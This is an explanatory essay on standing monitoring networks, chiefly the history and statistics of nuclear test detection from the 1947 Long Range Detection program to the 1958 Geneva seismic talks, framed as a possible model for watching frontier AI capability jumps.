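# Standing technical monitoring networks built before they were needed: nuclear test detection and frontier AI

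## What a standing monitoring network does

A standing monitoring network consists of instruments and staff that watch continuously for a class of event, whether or not anyone expects one soon. Tsunami warning systems and the networks that look for nuclear explosions both work this way. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) includes the glossary of a 2010 US intelligence estimate, which defined nuclear test monitoring as persistent global surveillance underground, underwater, in the atmosphere and in space. Governments began several of these networks before the explosion or treaty they were meant for.

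It is a newer question whether anyone could do the same for artificial intelligence. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, including those that developers have not released. A general-purpose model can handle a wide variety of tasks, from writing prose to writing software. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. It is only a partial guide to what the model can do, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements come increasingly from techniques applied after initial training. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, given tools and effort meant to bring out its best performance. A monitoring network would watch for a capability jump, which is a rise in what AI models can do that is much larger or faster than the recent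 trend.

### From signature to decision

Suppose a state explodes a nuclear device with a yield of one kiloton (kt), the energy of a thousand tonnes of TNT, in a shaft a few hundred metres deep. The explosion leaves a measurable trace, called a signature. Underground, the main signature is a seismic wave. Explosions elsewhere produce sound in the ocean, very low-pitched sound in the air (infrasound), or a flash and a radio pulse that satellites can detect. Most kinds of explosion can also release radioactive particles and gases that drift on the wind.

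A seismometer a thousand kilometres away records the wave on top of the constant small tremors from wind, surf and traffic. Detection means only noticing the signal above that background. A good station picks up tens or even hundreds of signals a day, many of them from local sources, so the next step is to work out which signals at different stations came from the same event. Analysts can then use the arrival times to calculate the event's location, time and depth.

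Identification, establishing what kind of event it was, is usually harder. An international bulletin regularly documents more than 600 earthquakes a day, and mining companies set off several million tons of chemical explosives a year, according to the National Research Council. Depth helps: an event well below ten kilometres is unlikely to be an explosion. The shape of the signal helps too. An explosion pushes outward on the rock and sends out strong compression waves, whereas an earthquake shears the rock and puts more of its energy into sideways and surface waves. Comparing the two can separate explosions from earthquakes, but it cannot show that an explosion was nuclear. For that, somebody has to collect radioactive debris or catch a distinctive signal by satellite. (The 2010 estimate reserves "identification" for the finding that an event was an explosion, and names the finding that it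 was nuclear "characterization". In the wider sense of the word, identification covers both.)

A monitoring network can detect many more explosions than it can identify. In 1958, experts from East and West met in Geneva to design a network for policing a test ban. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* (Scoville, 1959) reported that their design would detect a one-kiloton underground explosion but could distinguish only a small percentage of such explosions from earthquakes. Better instruments and closer stations have since narrowed this gap. By 2012, the National Research Council expected detection and identification capabilities to be about equal in many regions, though identification still needed work where the rock weakens shear waves.

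The location of an event often establishes who caused it (attribution), but at sea it may not. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory produced the *CTBT Technical Issues Handbook*, by Carrigan, Harben and colleagues, while states were still negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996. The handbook pointed out that a state testing in international waters might stay anonymous. Detecting a violation is less useful when nobody can identify the culprit, because there is nobody to respond to.

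The report that finally reaches a decision-maker is partly a political document. The CTBT's own network, the International Monitoring System (IMS), sends data from its stations to a centre in Vienna, which publishes bulletins of the events it has detected and located. Member states are responsible for identifying the events and attributing them. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Research and Development Plans and Accomplishments* describes the judgment on compliance as partly technical and partly political. States can also bring evidence from national technical means, the monitoring that a state does by itself without access to the territory it watches. The National Research Council judged the American system more sensitive than the IMS, but much of it is classified, and secret evidence is hard to use in an argument with other governments.

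### Thresholds, calibration and the decision line

A network's detection threshold is the smallest event that it detects with a stated reliability. The National Research Council uses 90 per cent confidence of detection at enough stations to estimate a location. By that standard, its thresholds for 2012 are about 200 tons of yield for distant stations and about 20 tons for stations within 1,600 kilometres. These figures apply to explosions in firm contact with the surrounding rock; a state can raise the threshold by muffling the blast in a large cavity. A network with this reliability misses one in ten explosions at the threshold and may still detect some smaller ones.

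Greater sensitivity also creates more work. About 21 seismic events a day exceed magnitude 4 worldwide, and the count grows roughly tenfold with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so extending a network's reach from magnitude 4 to magnitude 3 leaves analysts with about 210 events a day to explain.

Calibration means measuring how the instruments respond to events whose size and time are already known. What goes wrong without it is easy to calculate. Seismologists convert magnitude to yield with formulas of the form

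magnitude = A + 0.75 × log(yield in kt)

where A depends on the rock. It is 4.45 for eastern Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union tested, and 4.05 for Nevada, where the waves travel less well. An explosion of 10 kt in Kazakhstan therefore registers at magnitude 5.2. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to that reading would arrive at about 34 kt, more than three times the true yield, with every instrument in perfect order. To prevent errors of this kind, seismologists collect reference events, such as mining blasts and well-located earthquakes; the U.S. Department of Energy had more than 20,000 in its database by the end of the CTBT negotiations.

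Even a well-calibrated network produces ambiguous readings, and someone has to decide which ones warrant an alarm. Carrigan and colleagues set out four possible results: analysts recognise a violation, miss a violation, recognise compliance, or make a false accusation. Changing the threshold for an alarm reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only better evidence can reduce both. A government can set a tolerable rate of false accusations and accept the resulting misses, set the chance of catching a violation, or weigh the two errors by their consequences and by how likely it thinks cheating is.

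### Why rare events make alarms hard to trust

A false alarm is an alert that something other than the event sought has caused. When the event sought is rare, false alarms can outnumber real ones even if the instrument is very good. Let p be the chance of a real event in one check, where a check might be one day's air sample or one seismic event. Let d be the detection rate, the chance of an alarm if the event is real, and f the false-alarm rate, the chance of an alarm if it is not. Real events then produce alarms with probability pd, and harmless checks produce them with probability (1 − p)f, so the share of alarms that are real is

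P(real given alarm) = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

If 0.1 per cent of checks involve a real event (p = 0.001), 100,000 checks will include about 100 real events. A network that detects 90 per cent of them (d = 0.9) will catch 90. If it also raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the other 99,900 checks (f = 0.01), it will produce 999 false alarms. Of the 1,089 alarms in total, 90 will be real, or about 8 per cent.

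The formula is Bayes' theorem. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied it to software that looks for intruders in computer systems and concluded that the false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. The same is true in the example above, where a perfect detection rate would raise the 8 per cent only to 9, while cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise it to 47.

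Axelsson also believed that the person on duty would soon learn to ignore an alarm that was usually wrong. That is plausible, but he had not measured it, and the staff of at least one network kept following up alerts after many false alarms. The American alert that led to the discovery of the first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, was number 112, and natural events had caused the previous 111 (Burr 2009).

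Requiring two sensors to agree removes most false alarms. If the sensors are independent, both detect a real event with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and both raise a false alarm with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Now 100,000 checks give 81 real alarms and about 10 false ones, so about 89 per cent of alarms are real. However, the network also misses more real events, 19 per cent instead of 10.

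This result depends almost entirely on the sensors being independent. Two seismometers side by side will both respond to the same earthquake, so the second adds almost nothing. Suppose that one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms also sets off the second. The joint false-alarm rate is then 0.001, ten times what it would be if the sensors were independent, and the 89 per cent falls to about 45. This is a good reason to combine instruments that detect different physical effects. Lightning can trigger a false alarm in a radio receiver, and a meteor or a volcano can trigger one in an acoustic sensor, but none of these is likely to leave fresh fission products in an air filter. The U.S. Department of Energy says the IMS's sensors were chosen partly because they complement one another in this way.

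Even when two independent sensors agree, an alarm is still likely to be false if p is low enough. If the event is a hundred times rarer, at one chance in 100,000 per check, only 7 or 8 per cent of the pair's alarms are real, about the same share as for the single sensor at the original p. Lowering the detection threshold can unintentionally have this effect. The network then detects many more small earthquakes, and unless small tests are correspondingly common, any one event is less likely to be a test.

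An alarm that is probably false can still be useful if it only triggers a closer look. In the worked example, a single sensor's alarm raises the chance of a real event from 0.1 per cent to 8 per cent, which is enough to justify sending an aircraft for air samples but hardly enough to accuse a government. Carrigan and colleagues describe verification as routine monitoring followed by investigation of suspicious events. Such a system is limited by how many investigations the parties will pay for and permit. By Scoville's account, the network designed by the Geneva experts would have left 20 to 100 events a year unidentified at yields of five kilotons or more, each a candidate for an inspection on a country's territory.

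A long record without alarms is poor evidence that a monitoring network works. If the probability of a real event on a given day is p = 0.001, at least 99.9 per cent of days without an alarm will have no real event, even if all the instruments are broken. The network's operators therefore have to show that it works by other means, chiefly by checking that it detects events they already know about.

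### Warning and after-the-fact detection

A network that detects seismic waves or radioactive clouds can report a nuclear explosion only after it has happened, however good the instruments are. The report may come within minutes or much later. The Geneva experts estimated that ground stations would take 5 to 20 days to collect fallout, and that aircraft would take 2 to 5 days if their crews knew roughly where to look.

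Warning of a test requires detecting preparations for it, which have different signatures from the test itself. Carrigan and colleagues note that before a test in a borehole, a very large drill rig appears, followed by a tower, cranes, cables and trailers full of measuring equipment. They add that such equipment does not reliably indicate a test. A state that tests in a tunnel can also put most or all of its measuring equipment underground. Warning leaves time to intervene, but it tends to be less certain than detection after the fact, because the preparations may resemble other work and the state may call off the test.

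A network that can only report events after they happen may still prevent some, by deterring states that expect to be exposed if they test. The chance of exposure need not be high. In an example from the same handbook, a 50 per cent chance of recognition is enough to deter a certain country, so raising the chance further adds no deterrence against it. This argument assumes that the state knows about the network and cares about being caught, and it does not apply to accidents.

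### Three meanings of "before it was needed"

A monitoring network can exist before the first event it is meant to detect. In the clearest case, the US Army's chief of staff ordered a detection system in September 1947, and by Burr's account an interim network was running routinely by the spring of 1949, a few months before the first Soviet nuclear test.

A network can also precede a treaty. The National Research Council observes that the United States could monitor nuclear tests long before any treaty limited them. By then other states had tested many times, so there was plenty to detect even without a rule to check it against.

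Finally, a network can run before its treaty enters into force and becomes binding. The CTBT opened for signature in 1996. According to *Nuclear Explosion*, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, it is not in force because some of the states that must ratify it have not done so. The IMS already operates, and the National Research Council advised the United States to support it whether or not the treaty ever enters into force.

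The phrase "before it was needed" partly reflects hindsight, because in every one of these cases somebody already feared the event. Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, wanted a detection system to avoid what he called, as quoted by Burr, an "atomic Pearl Harbor". Intelligence analysts also expected a Soviet bomb but saw less urgency, giving mid-1953 as the most probable date. The governments that negotiated test bans worried about secret tests by the other side, and the designers of the IMS had decades of testing behind them. The builders had a threat in mind but lacked a date, or a binding rule. People are also more likely to apply the label to fears that came true. If the Soviet Union had never built a bomb, few people would now describe the 1947 program as early.

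## The US Long Range Detection program, 1947 to 1949

The Long Range Detection program was the US government's effort to detect foreign atomic explosions. The Air Force ran it, and from August 1948 did so through an office called AFOAT-1 (Air Force Office of Atomic Energy-1). The program's network became known as the Atomic Energy Detection System. In September 1949 the network detected the first Soviet test within a week by collecting radioactive debris over the Pacific. Several scientists the government consulted had expected that method to fail.

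### An order without money

In September 1946 Hoyt Vandenberg, head of the Central Intelligence Group (the CIA's predecessor), wrote to Leslie Groves, the general who had run the wartime bomb project. Northrup and Rock, two of the program's scientists, later wrote in a classified CIA journal that Vandenberg had proposed continuous surveillance of the atmosphere and asked what instruments would suit it. Groves replied at the end of December that detection was feasible, but that the instruments and procedures needed development and the system would need fast communications.

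On 14 March 1947 the Group asked the armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to join a planning committee. In April Lewis Strauss, who had recently joined the AEC, argued in a memo that continuous monitoring of radioactivity in the upper atmosphere might be the only way to discover another nation's test. The Group's invitation came before this memo, and Northrup and Rock leave open whether Strauss had prompted the invitation, though Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* (2006) treats the Group's work as a response to him.

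The committee reported in June. Its plan, in the Central Intelligence Group's *Long Range Detection of Atomic Explosions* (1947), was to find the time and place of every large explosion on earth and establish "beyond all doubt" whether it was atomic. Acoustic stations and seismographs would locate the explosion, ships and aircraft would collect samples near the scene, and laboratories would analyse the samples. The committee expected the network to take about two years to complete.

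The committee wanted air sampling to start immediately, which was already possible. Nobody could recognise bomb debris without first knowing what the air normally contained, and further American tests would soon change its contents. The committee added that these early flights might by chance collect traces of a foreign explosion. The flights did collect such traces two years later, when most of the planned network was not yet in place.

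David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, called the two-year estimate unacceptable, but by the end of the summer no service had orders to begin. According to Invention & Technology, Strauss went to James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, who assumed somebody was already watching. Strauss warned him that if the armed services would not do the monitoring, the AEC would have to ask Congress for aircraft, and Congress would then learn that nobody had been doing it.

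On 16 September 1947 Dwight Eisenhower, the Army's chief of staff, made the Army Air Forces responsible for detecting atomic explosions anywhere in the world. He told them to make the most of existing people and facilities. As Northrup and Rock point out, he provided no money and set no priority.

### Expert doubt and Operation Fitzwilliam

The June committee had judged that the necessary instruments were "actually or potentially" available. In December 1947, an advisory panel under J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, expressed "grave doubts" that they were either.

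Oppenheimer believed that a bomb exploding high in the air would leave particles too few and too small for anyone to collect at a distance. He also thought that such an explosion would barely shake the ground and that its sound might carry only a few hundred miles. In March 1948 the Air Force brought together officers and scientists, including the physicist Edward Teller, to discuss the problem. They agreed that only seismic detection had promise, and only for tests on the ground.

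One of those present was Frederick Henriques, chief scientist of Tracerlab, a two-year-old Boston company that made radiation instruments. Tracerlab had become involved in the program by chance. One of its engineers, while repairing equipment at an Army laboratory, heard that the Army was about to buy many such instruments for a secret purpose. Henriques guessed the purpose and offered staff to operate the instruments. On the night of the March meeting, he stayed up doing calculations and concluded that the vaporised bomb material would condense as it cooled, forming particles large enough for a filter to catch.

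The government could check this within weeks, because it was about to explode three bombs at Eniwetok Atoll in the Pacific, in the Sandstone test series. Forrestal, by now Secretary of Defense, had asked for detection methods to be tried there. The planners of Operation Fitzwilliam, the Air Force's part in the tests, had about six weeks to prepare, and much of the radiation equipment arrived too late to be calibrated properly. Tracerlab ran a two-week course for the operators. The money came from leftover Manhattan Project funds, which Strauss helped to borrow from the AEC, and from advances by other agencies.

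The U.S. Air Force's *Report of Operation Fitzwilliam Vol 1* (1948) reports disappointing results for most of the methods. Seismographs picked up signals only within 500 miles, and analysts could not have reliably distinguished a distant underground explosion from a small earthquake. Acoustic sensors reached 1,000 to 1,700 miles, but their reliability was unknown. Radiation counters on the ground reached about 600 miles, because too little debris came down to the surface beyond that.

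Filter papers on aircraft collected debris from all three explosions at distances of thousands of miles, according to Invention & Technology. A filter accumulates particles from a large volume of air, while a counter responds only to the radioactivity around it. The Air Force estimated that filters could detect concentrations about a thousand times lower than counters could. Filters also gave chemists debris to analyse, and the Air Force considered this analysis the only way to prove an atomic explosion beyond question.

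The papers also settled the argument about particles in Henriques's favour. When laid on photographic film, they produced separate small spots. Fission products (the radioactive atoms left when uranium or plutonium splits) attached to ordinary dust would have darkened the film evenly. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Report of Operation Fitzwilliam Vol IV*, researchers isolated 300 particles, mostly spherical and between 2 and 45 microns across (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre).

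Fitzwilliam was still easier than detecting a secret test. The bombs exploded near ground level, so the results did not fully resolve Oppenheimer's point about high bursts. The crews also knew where and roughly when to look, and a headquarters at Eniwetok directed aircraft towards the predicted path of each cloud. As a calibration exercise, Fitzwilliam did not show how often a routine patrol would encounter a cloud from an unannounced test.

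### From a filter paper to a date

By April 1949 a weather squadron in Alaska was flying two regular missions a day in WB-29s, bombers converted for weather observation. One went to the North Pole and back, and the other went to Japan and returned the next day. Air from the Soviet Union generally moves east across the North Pacific, crossing these routes.

At Sandstone, each aircraft carried two sheets of filter paper, 8 by 18 inches, in a box on its underside. About 30,000 cubic feet of air (850 cubic metres) passed through each sheet every hour. On the later patrols, the crew depressurised the aircraft every three hours to put in fresh paper. Northrup and Rock say that nobody had told the crews what the papers were for.

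After landing, technicians measured each paper with a Geiger counter, in counts per minute. Every paper showed some radioactivity, because radon and a related gas seep out of the ground and decay into radioactive atoms that stick to dust. These natural products decay quickly. The Air Force found one component with a half-life of 30 to 50 minutes and another of 10 to 15 hours, so measurements begun four hours after the flight could usually distinguish them from fission products. The longer-lived component could still mislead an analyst for up to three days.

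AFOAT-1 needed a rule for when to investigate. After Sandstone it set an alert threshold of 100 counts per minute for aircraft filters, and on 1 August 1949, having gained experience, it halved this to 50. (This threshold is an amount of radioactivity on a sheet of paper. The network's detection threshold, as a yield, depended also on the winds, the height of the explosion and the flight schedule.)

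The next task was to date the debris. A rough method uses the rate at which its total radioactivity falls. The physicists Way and Wigner had worked out that for mixed fission products

A = k / t^1.2

where A is the activity in counts per minute, t is the time since the explosion and k is a constant that depends on the size of the sample. Suppose a paper loses 10 per cent of its activity in one day. The formula then puts the explosion 10.9 days before the first count. But measurements on the Sandstone papers gave an exponent of 1.0 instead of 1.2, and with that value the same reading means 9 days. An analyst with perfect counts could therefore be two days out.

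Radiochemical dating is more precise. An explosion creates many fission products at one moment and in proportions that chemists can measure beforehand, and each then decays at its own rate. If two isotopes have half-lives h₁ and h₂, with h₁ the shorter, the time since the explosion is

t = log₂(R₀/R) / (1/h₁ − 1/h₂)

where R₀ is the ratio of their activities just after the explosion and R is the ratio in the sample. Molybdenum-99 has a half-life of 2.7 days and barium-140 one of about 13 days. If the ratio of molybdenum to barium has fallen to a quarter of its starting value, the debris is 6.8 days old. The size of the sample drops out of the calculation, which helps when a patrol may have caught only the edge of a cloud.

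Tracerlab's chemists dissolved the papers, separated several elements and calculated what they called a "birthday" for each isotope. Matching birthdays pointed to an explosion. A reactor produces fission products continuously over weeks or months, so debris from a reactor accident would give different dates.

### One hundred and eleven false alarms

Interim surveillance began in August 1948. If the count of alerts also began then, AFOAT-1 handled about two alerts a week over the following year. It treated each one as a possible Soviet test until it could attribute it to a volcanic explosion, an earthquake or a normal variation in background radioactivity.

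Some of the confusion came from the Americans' own aircraft. About a month after Sandstone, filter papers from routine flights out of Guam began to show real fission products, because the planes had flown through or near the test clouds and were still contaminated.

Another false alarm came in mid-August 1949. Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford recall in *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* that AFOAT-1 alerted their group at the Naval Research Laboratory, which then found no bomb debris in its own system. According to *Invention & Technology*, though, the repeated analyses gave Tracerlab the chance to perfect its technique before it had a real sample.

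### Alert 112

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 29 August 1949. On 3 September a WB-29 flew a routine mission from Misawa in Japan to Eielson in Alaska. One of its filter papers, exposed for three hours at 18,000 feet, gave a radioactivity reading of 85 counts per minute.

That was above the new threshold of 50 but below the old one of 100. It would be tempting to conclude that the change on 1 August had saved the detection. However, a second paper from the same aircraft soon gave 153, so the flight would probably have raised an alert under the old rule as well. (Invention & Technology puts the reading at four times the alert level, which fits neither paper.)

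On the Saturday of a holiday weekend, the second paper left for Tracerlab in California, a three-day journey. Meanwhile, technicians in Alaska kept measuring the first paper, and analysts in Washington plotted its decay. The curve looked increasingly like that of fresh fission products. The analysts still hesitated because a chart in their centre showed the latest intelligence estimate, which put the earliest possible Soviet test in 1951.

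AFOAT-1 sent out more aircraft to find the rest of the cloud. One sample taken two days after the first reached 20 times the alert level. Northrup and Rock count 92 special flights between 3 and 16 September, which collected more than 500 radioactive samples, 167 of them above 1,000 counts per minute. With that many samples, a faulty counter or one contaminated aircraft could no longer explain the signal.

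The source of the debris was not yet established. On 9 September Hillenkoetter, the director of central intelligence, told President Truman about the unusual radioactivity but reported no confirmation of an atomic explosion. He listed other possible sources: a volcano that had erupted in northern Japan on 2 September, the American plutonium plant at Hanford, and waste or an accident at a Soviet plant (Lynch, 2019, *How the U.S. Found Out About Russia's First Nuclear Test*).

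The Americans also told the British that the cloud was heading for the north of Scotland. Britain had its own sampling flights, but Burr notes that the next was not due until 14 September. The British ordered special flights, which found more traces of the test.

The US Navy had a separate method, called Project Rainbarrel. Friedman and his colleagues had noticed that rain carries radioactive particles down with it, so a clean roof could serve as a large collector. They put up aluminium roofs of a thousand square feet in Washington and at Kodiak in Alaska and piped the rainwater into tanks. They added aluminium sulphate to make the suspended particles clump together and sink, and chemists analysed the sludge. In July 1948, before the stations were ready, the team sampled ponds in Alaska, found no fission products, and concluded that no Soviet air burst had occurred for several years.

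The rain method worked only when it rained, as critics of the project had pointed out. But rain fell at Kodiak in the right weeks of September 1949, and the samples were very radioactive. The chemists used them to date the explosion to no earlier than 24 August and separated a little plutonium from them. A later analysis of the plutonium's isotopes indicated that it came from an explosion and not a reactor accident.

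Tracerlab gave the most precise date, midnight Greenwich time at the start of 29 August, which was an hour from the actual time of the test. AFOAT-1 more cautiously reported 27 to 30 August. Los Alamos, working on its own sample, agreed that the material consisted of fission products but could say only that most of it was probably a month old or less.

The chemists also learned about the bomb's design, after another calibration. They had found neptunium, which forms when uranium absorbs neutrons, but had no measurements for interpreting the amount. Los Alamos irradiated reference material over the weekend of 10 September, which allowed Tracerlab to conclude that the device contained a substantial quantity of natural uranium. AFOAT-1 identified the device as a plutonium bomb with a uranium shell around the core.

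Vannevar Bush, the government's wartime head of scientific research, led a panel, including Oppenheimer, that reviewed the evidence. The panel considered several alternative explanations and concluded on 20 September that an atomic bomb had exploded. Some officials wanted a few more days of analysis before the announcement, but rumours were about to reach the public, and Truman announced the test on 23 September, 25 days after it.

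The debris did not show who had exploded the bomb. Weather analysts traced the contaminated air back to Asia, where the Soviet Union was the only plausible source. Acoustic and seismic records initially contributed nothing. When AFOAT-1 checked again, it found weak sound signals at two stations and apparently used them to fix the place to within 100 miles and the time to within 10 minutes. Even so, according to Burr in *Documents on the U.S. Atomic Energy Detection System*, it ranked the actual test site as one of the less probable areas.

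### The budget dispute

AFOAT-1 nearly lost much of its research money during this time. In August 1948 it had asked for $30 million for research and development in the 1949 fiscal year. The Research and Development Board was the Defense Department body that reviewed the services' research budgets, and its atomic energy committee, which Oppenheimer also chaired, reduced the request.

The Board's committee was willing to fund work on nuclear debris and studies of how to tell explosions from earthquakes, but not acoustic research, which it considered unpromising at long range and more ambiguous than radiochemistry. AFOAT-1 appealed, but the Board backed its committee. The $30 million fell to $12 million and then to $6 million.

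These figures come from Northrup and Rock, who worked for the losing side. Friedman and colleagues partly support the size of the request, recalling that AFOAT-1 wanted $32 million for its filter flights while the Navy asked for $80,000 for a rainwater network. The two sums are not directly comparable, because aircraft could search for a radioactive cloud while rooftop collection depended on rain, but the gap explains why some people thought the Air Force's plan extravagant.

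In March 1949 Vandenberg, by then the Air Force's chief of staff, appealed to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Their reply was too vague for the Board, which appointed another panel of consultants to study the matter that summer. When the panel reported in September, the Soviet debris was already in the laboratories. The consultants recommended cutting the research and reducing the year's budget to less than AFOAT-1 had already committed. By 16 September their advice had been approved, and the Board ordered AFOAT-1 to stop spending. AFOAT-1 persuaded the Board's chairman, Karl Compton, to withdraw the order because of what it was working on.

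The sceptics' case was partly reasonable, since they had supported the one method that detected the 1949 test, and the acoustic network produced nothing in time for Truman's announcement. But a later search of the acoustic records showed that acoustic detection could contribute, and by 1958 it was essential for detecting small tests. The Soviet test settled the argument after two years of inconclusive memoranda, and Burr reports that the Air Force then obtained the resources for a full network of acoustic, seismic and radiological stations.

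### The estimate of mid-1953

The intelligence analysts who favoured mid-1953 had thought a first Soviet test possible as early as mid-1950. In a July 1949 assessment, six weeks before the test, several agencies kept the 1953 date and put the earliest date at mid-1951 if the Soviets were using only one method to make bomb fuel. On 20 September, the day the Bush panel gave its verdict, the CIA's estimates office repeated in a paper that mid-1953 was the most probable date.

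Hillenkoetter later told a congressional committee that the error in predicting the first Soviet bomb was only "a few months". This was true of the earliest possible date, mid-1950, but the most probable date was almost four years late. The senators, who had the written estimates in front of them, were unconvinced.

The patrols flew regardless of the estimate. If the government had scheduled its network to be ready for the most probable date, it might have had no aircraft over the Pacific in September 1949, and fission products with half-lives of days would have decayed before the network was ready. The estimate still weakened the case for urgency during the budget dispute, and it led the staff to doubt a reading that they might otherwise have accepted sooner.

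### What the network could not do

The network gave no warning of the Soviet test, although other sources had provided some evidence of the preparations. Secret agents had obtained detailed information about eastern Germany's production of distilled calcium, which the Soviet Union needed to make uranium metal. Burr finds that the CIA's estimates office failed to consider this information.

AFOAT-1 later also watched for preparations by measuring krypton-85, a gas that escapes when a country produces plutonium. In 1964, satellite photographs allowed the United States to announce China's first test before it happened. But such warnings remained unreliable. In 1998, American analysts failed to predict India's tests, although the seismic network detected them as they occurred.

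The other large gap was geographic. In April 1958, *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* (Lay, 1958) circulated the results of a study on whether the government could monitor a halt in testing, including AFOAT-1's assessment of its own network. By then the network had ten acoustic stations, eight seismic stations and eight stations that listened for the radio pulse of an explosion, as well as filter flights from Japan, Alaska and England. It had identified 48 Soviet tests. Five were detected only on the filter papers, while four left no debris that the aircraft could find, which is a strong argument for using more than one kind of sensor.

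AFOAT-1 put the chance of detecting and identifying an explosion in the Soviet Union or China, between the surface and 50,000 feet, at 90 to 100 per cent for yields of 10 kt or more and 30 per cent for 3 kt. Routine patrols could miss debris at high altitude because they flew no higher than about 30,000 feet and spent much of their time well below that. After one American test of 3 kt at high altitude, aircraft found debris at 40,000 feet over Washington but none at 10,000 or 20,000 feet between there and Bermuda. Later seismic research addressed the problem of underground tests, which would leave no debris in the air.

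Far from the Soviet Union, the network might miss an explosion of several hundred kilotons, or even a megaton. The British had given AFOAT-1 the time and place of their twelve tests in Australia in advance, but its seismic, radio and debris-sampling equipment detected none of them, and its acoustic stations missed six. The stations were too far away, few aircraft collected samples in the southern hemisphere, and thunderstorms along the equator drowned out radio pulses from beyond it.

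AFOAT-1 proposed about 30 more ground stations, mostly in the southern hemisphere, and more sampling flights. It expected these to detect tests of 20 kt or more in remote areas. The intelligence agencies doubted that the Soviet Union would test so far from home, because the agencies would almost certainly notice the preparations. They admitted that proving such a test would be difficult without fresh debris and some way of linking it to Soviet operations.

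## Seismic networks for a test ban, 1958 to the 1970s

From 1958 to 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. The negotiations ended with the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which left underground testing legal. The main technical dispute was whether seismometers could distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. This dispute led the US government to pay for a large research program, Vela Uniform, and for new seismic networks, which reached full strength only after the negotiations had ended.

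### Why underground tests were the hard case

AFOAT-1 had identified the first Soviet bomb from its debris, but a deep underground explosion traps its debris in the rock and gives off no useful sound or radio pulse. That leaves only seismic waves, which earthquakes produce too.

The first fully contained underground explosion, code-named Rainier, took place in Nevada on 19 September 1957 and had a yield of 1.7 kt. The United States tested underground because of fallout. In 1956 it had lost up to three weeks at a time waiting for a suitable wind, according to Richards and Zavales (1996) in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*.

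The AEC announced that no seismometer more than 250 miles (400 kilometres) away had detected the Rainier nuclear test. After scientists protested, it raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres because of one recording from Alaska. But that recording contains many other signals about as large within the same 24 hours, so an analyst who did not know the time of the explosion could hardly have picked it out. About ten earthquakes a day produce waves the size of Rainier's.

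Early in 1958 an American panel under the physicist Hans Bethe concluded that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, with mobile inspection teams, could detect underground explosions down to one or two kilotons. But the panel had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, Rainier.

### The Conference of Experts

Scientists from four Western and four Eastern countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 to design a monitoring system. Soviet officials saw the meeting as a formality on the way to a treaty, while the Americans wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

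The experts accepted only one way of telling earthquakes from explosions, the direction in which the ground first moves. That first motion comes from the P wave, the fastest seismic wave, which travels through the earth's interior much as sound does through air. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so the ground at some stations should first move down. The Western delegates wanted clear first motions from at least five stations before classifying an event as an earthquake. This largely determined the size of the network, because the P wave from a small event is clear at only a limited number of places.

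The American physicists Harold Brown and Richard Latter calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events down to 1 kt would take about 650 stations worldwide. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 and suggested that existing earthquake observatories could do the rest. The Western side objected that a government could make an explosion look like an earthquake by switching a few wires at its own observatory to reverse the recorded first motion.

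William Penney, who led the British delegation, proposed the compromise both sides accepted: 160 to 170 control posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and about ten ships. According to Scoville, the posts would stand about 1,000 kilometres apart in earthquake zones and about 1,700 elsewhere on the continents, with some 30 specialists at each. Between 15 and 20 posts would be on Soviet territory, which he considered a major political concession. Because the network was smaller, the experts relaxed their goal to identifying 90 per cent of events at 5 kt.

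The network could not identify some events each year, 20 by the Soviet estimate and 100 by the American. The West wanted inspectors to visit the site of every one. The Soviet Union wanted a control commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member. The experts left this disagreement to the diplomats, who began work on 31 October.

### Hardtack II and the theory of the big hole

The United States ran one more test series, Hardtack II, in October 1958 before joining a moratorium. Richards and Zavales judge that only two of its underground explosions, Logan (5 kt) and Blanca (19 kt), produced records good enough to assess the Geneva system.

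The signals were only about 60 per cent as strong as Rainier had led seismologists to expect. Each unit of magnitude stands for a tenfold difference in ground motion, so a drop to 60 per cent lowers the magnitude by about 0.2. The seismologists concluded that the seven best stations had recorded Rainier unusually strongly, and they revised its magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06. Beyond 2,000 kilometres, the first motion was also weaker than expected compared with the rest of the signal. A working group convened by AFOAT-1 concluded that what the experts had said about 5-kiloton explosions applied more nearly to 20-kiloton ones.

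The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records how senior officials received this news in December 1958. James Fisk, who had led the American experts in Geneva, told them that the ability to detect explosions had changed little and that the real loss was in the ability to identify them. He also warned that much was still uncertain and that more tests could move the figures either way.

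Carl Romney, a seismologist at AFOAT-1, told Congress in 1959 that seismologists would be unable to tell 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China, from 5-kiloton explosions. According to Richards and Zavales, it was apparent by the early 1970s that the true figure for those two countries was about zero.

Several errors had pushed his estimate in the same direction. Romney assumed about 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, whereas the modern count is about 7,500, and he underestimated how small an event a global network could detect. According to the National Security Archive (2003), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, Air Force scientists began to doubt their figures for small Soviet earthquakes, but the work was so highly classified that several years passed before anyone found the mistake.

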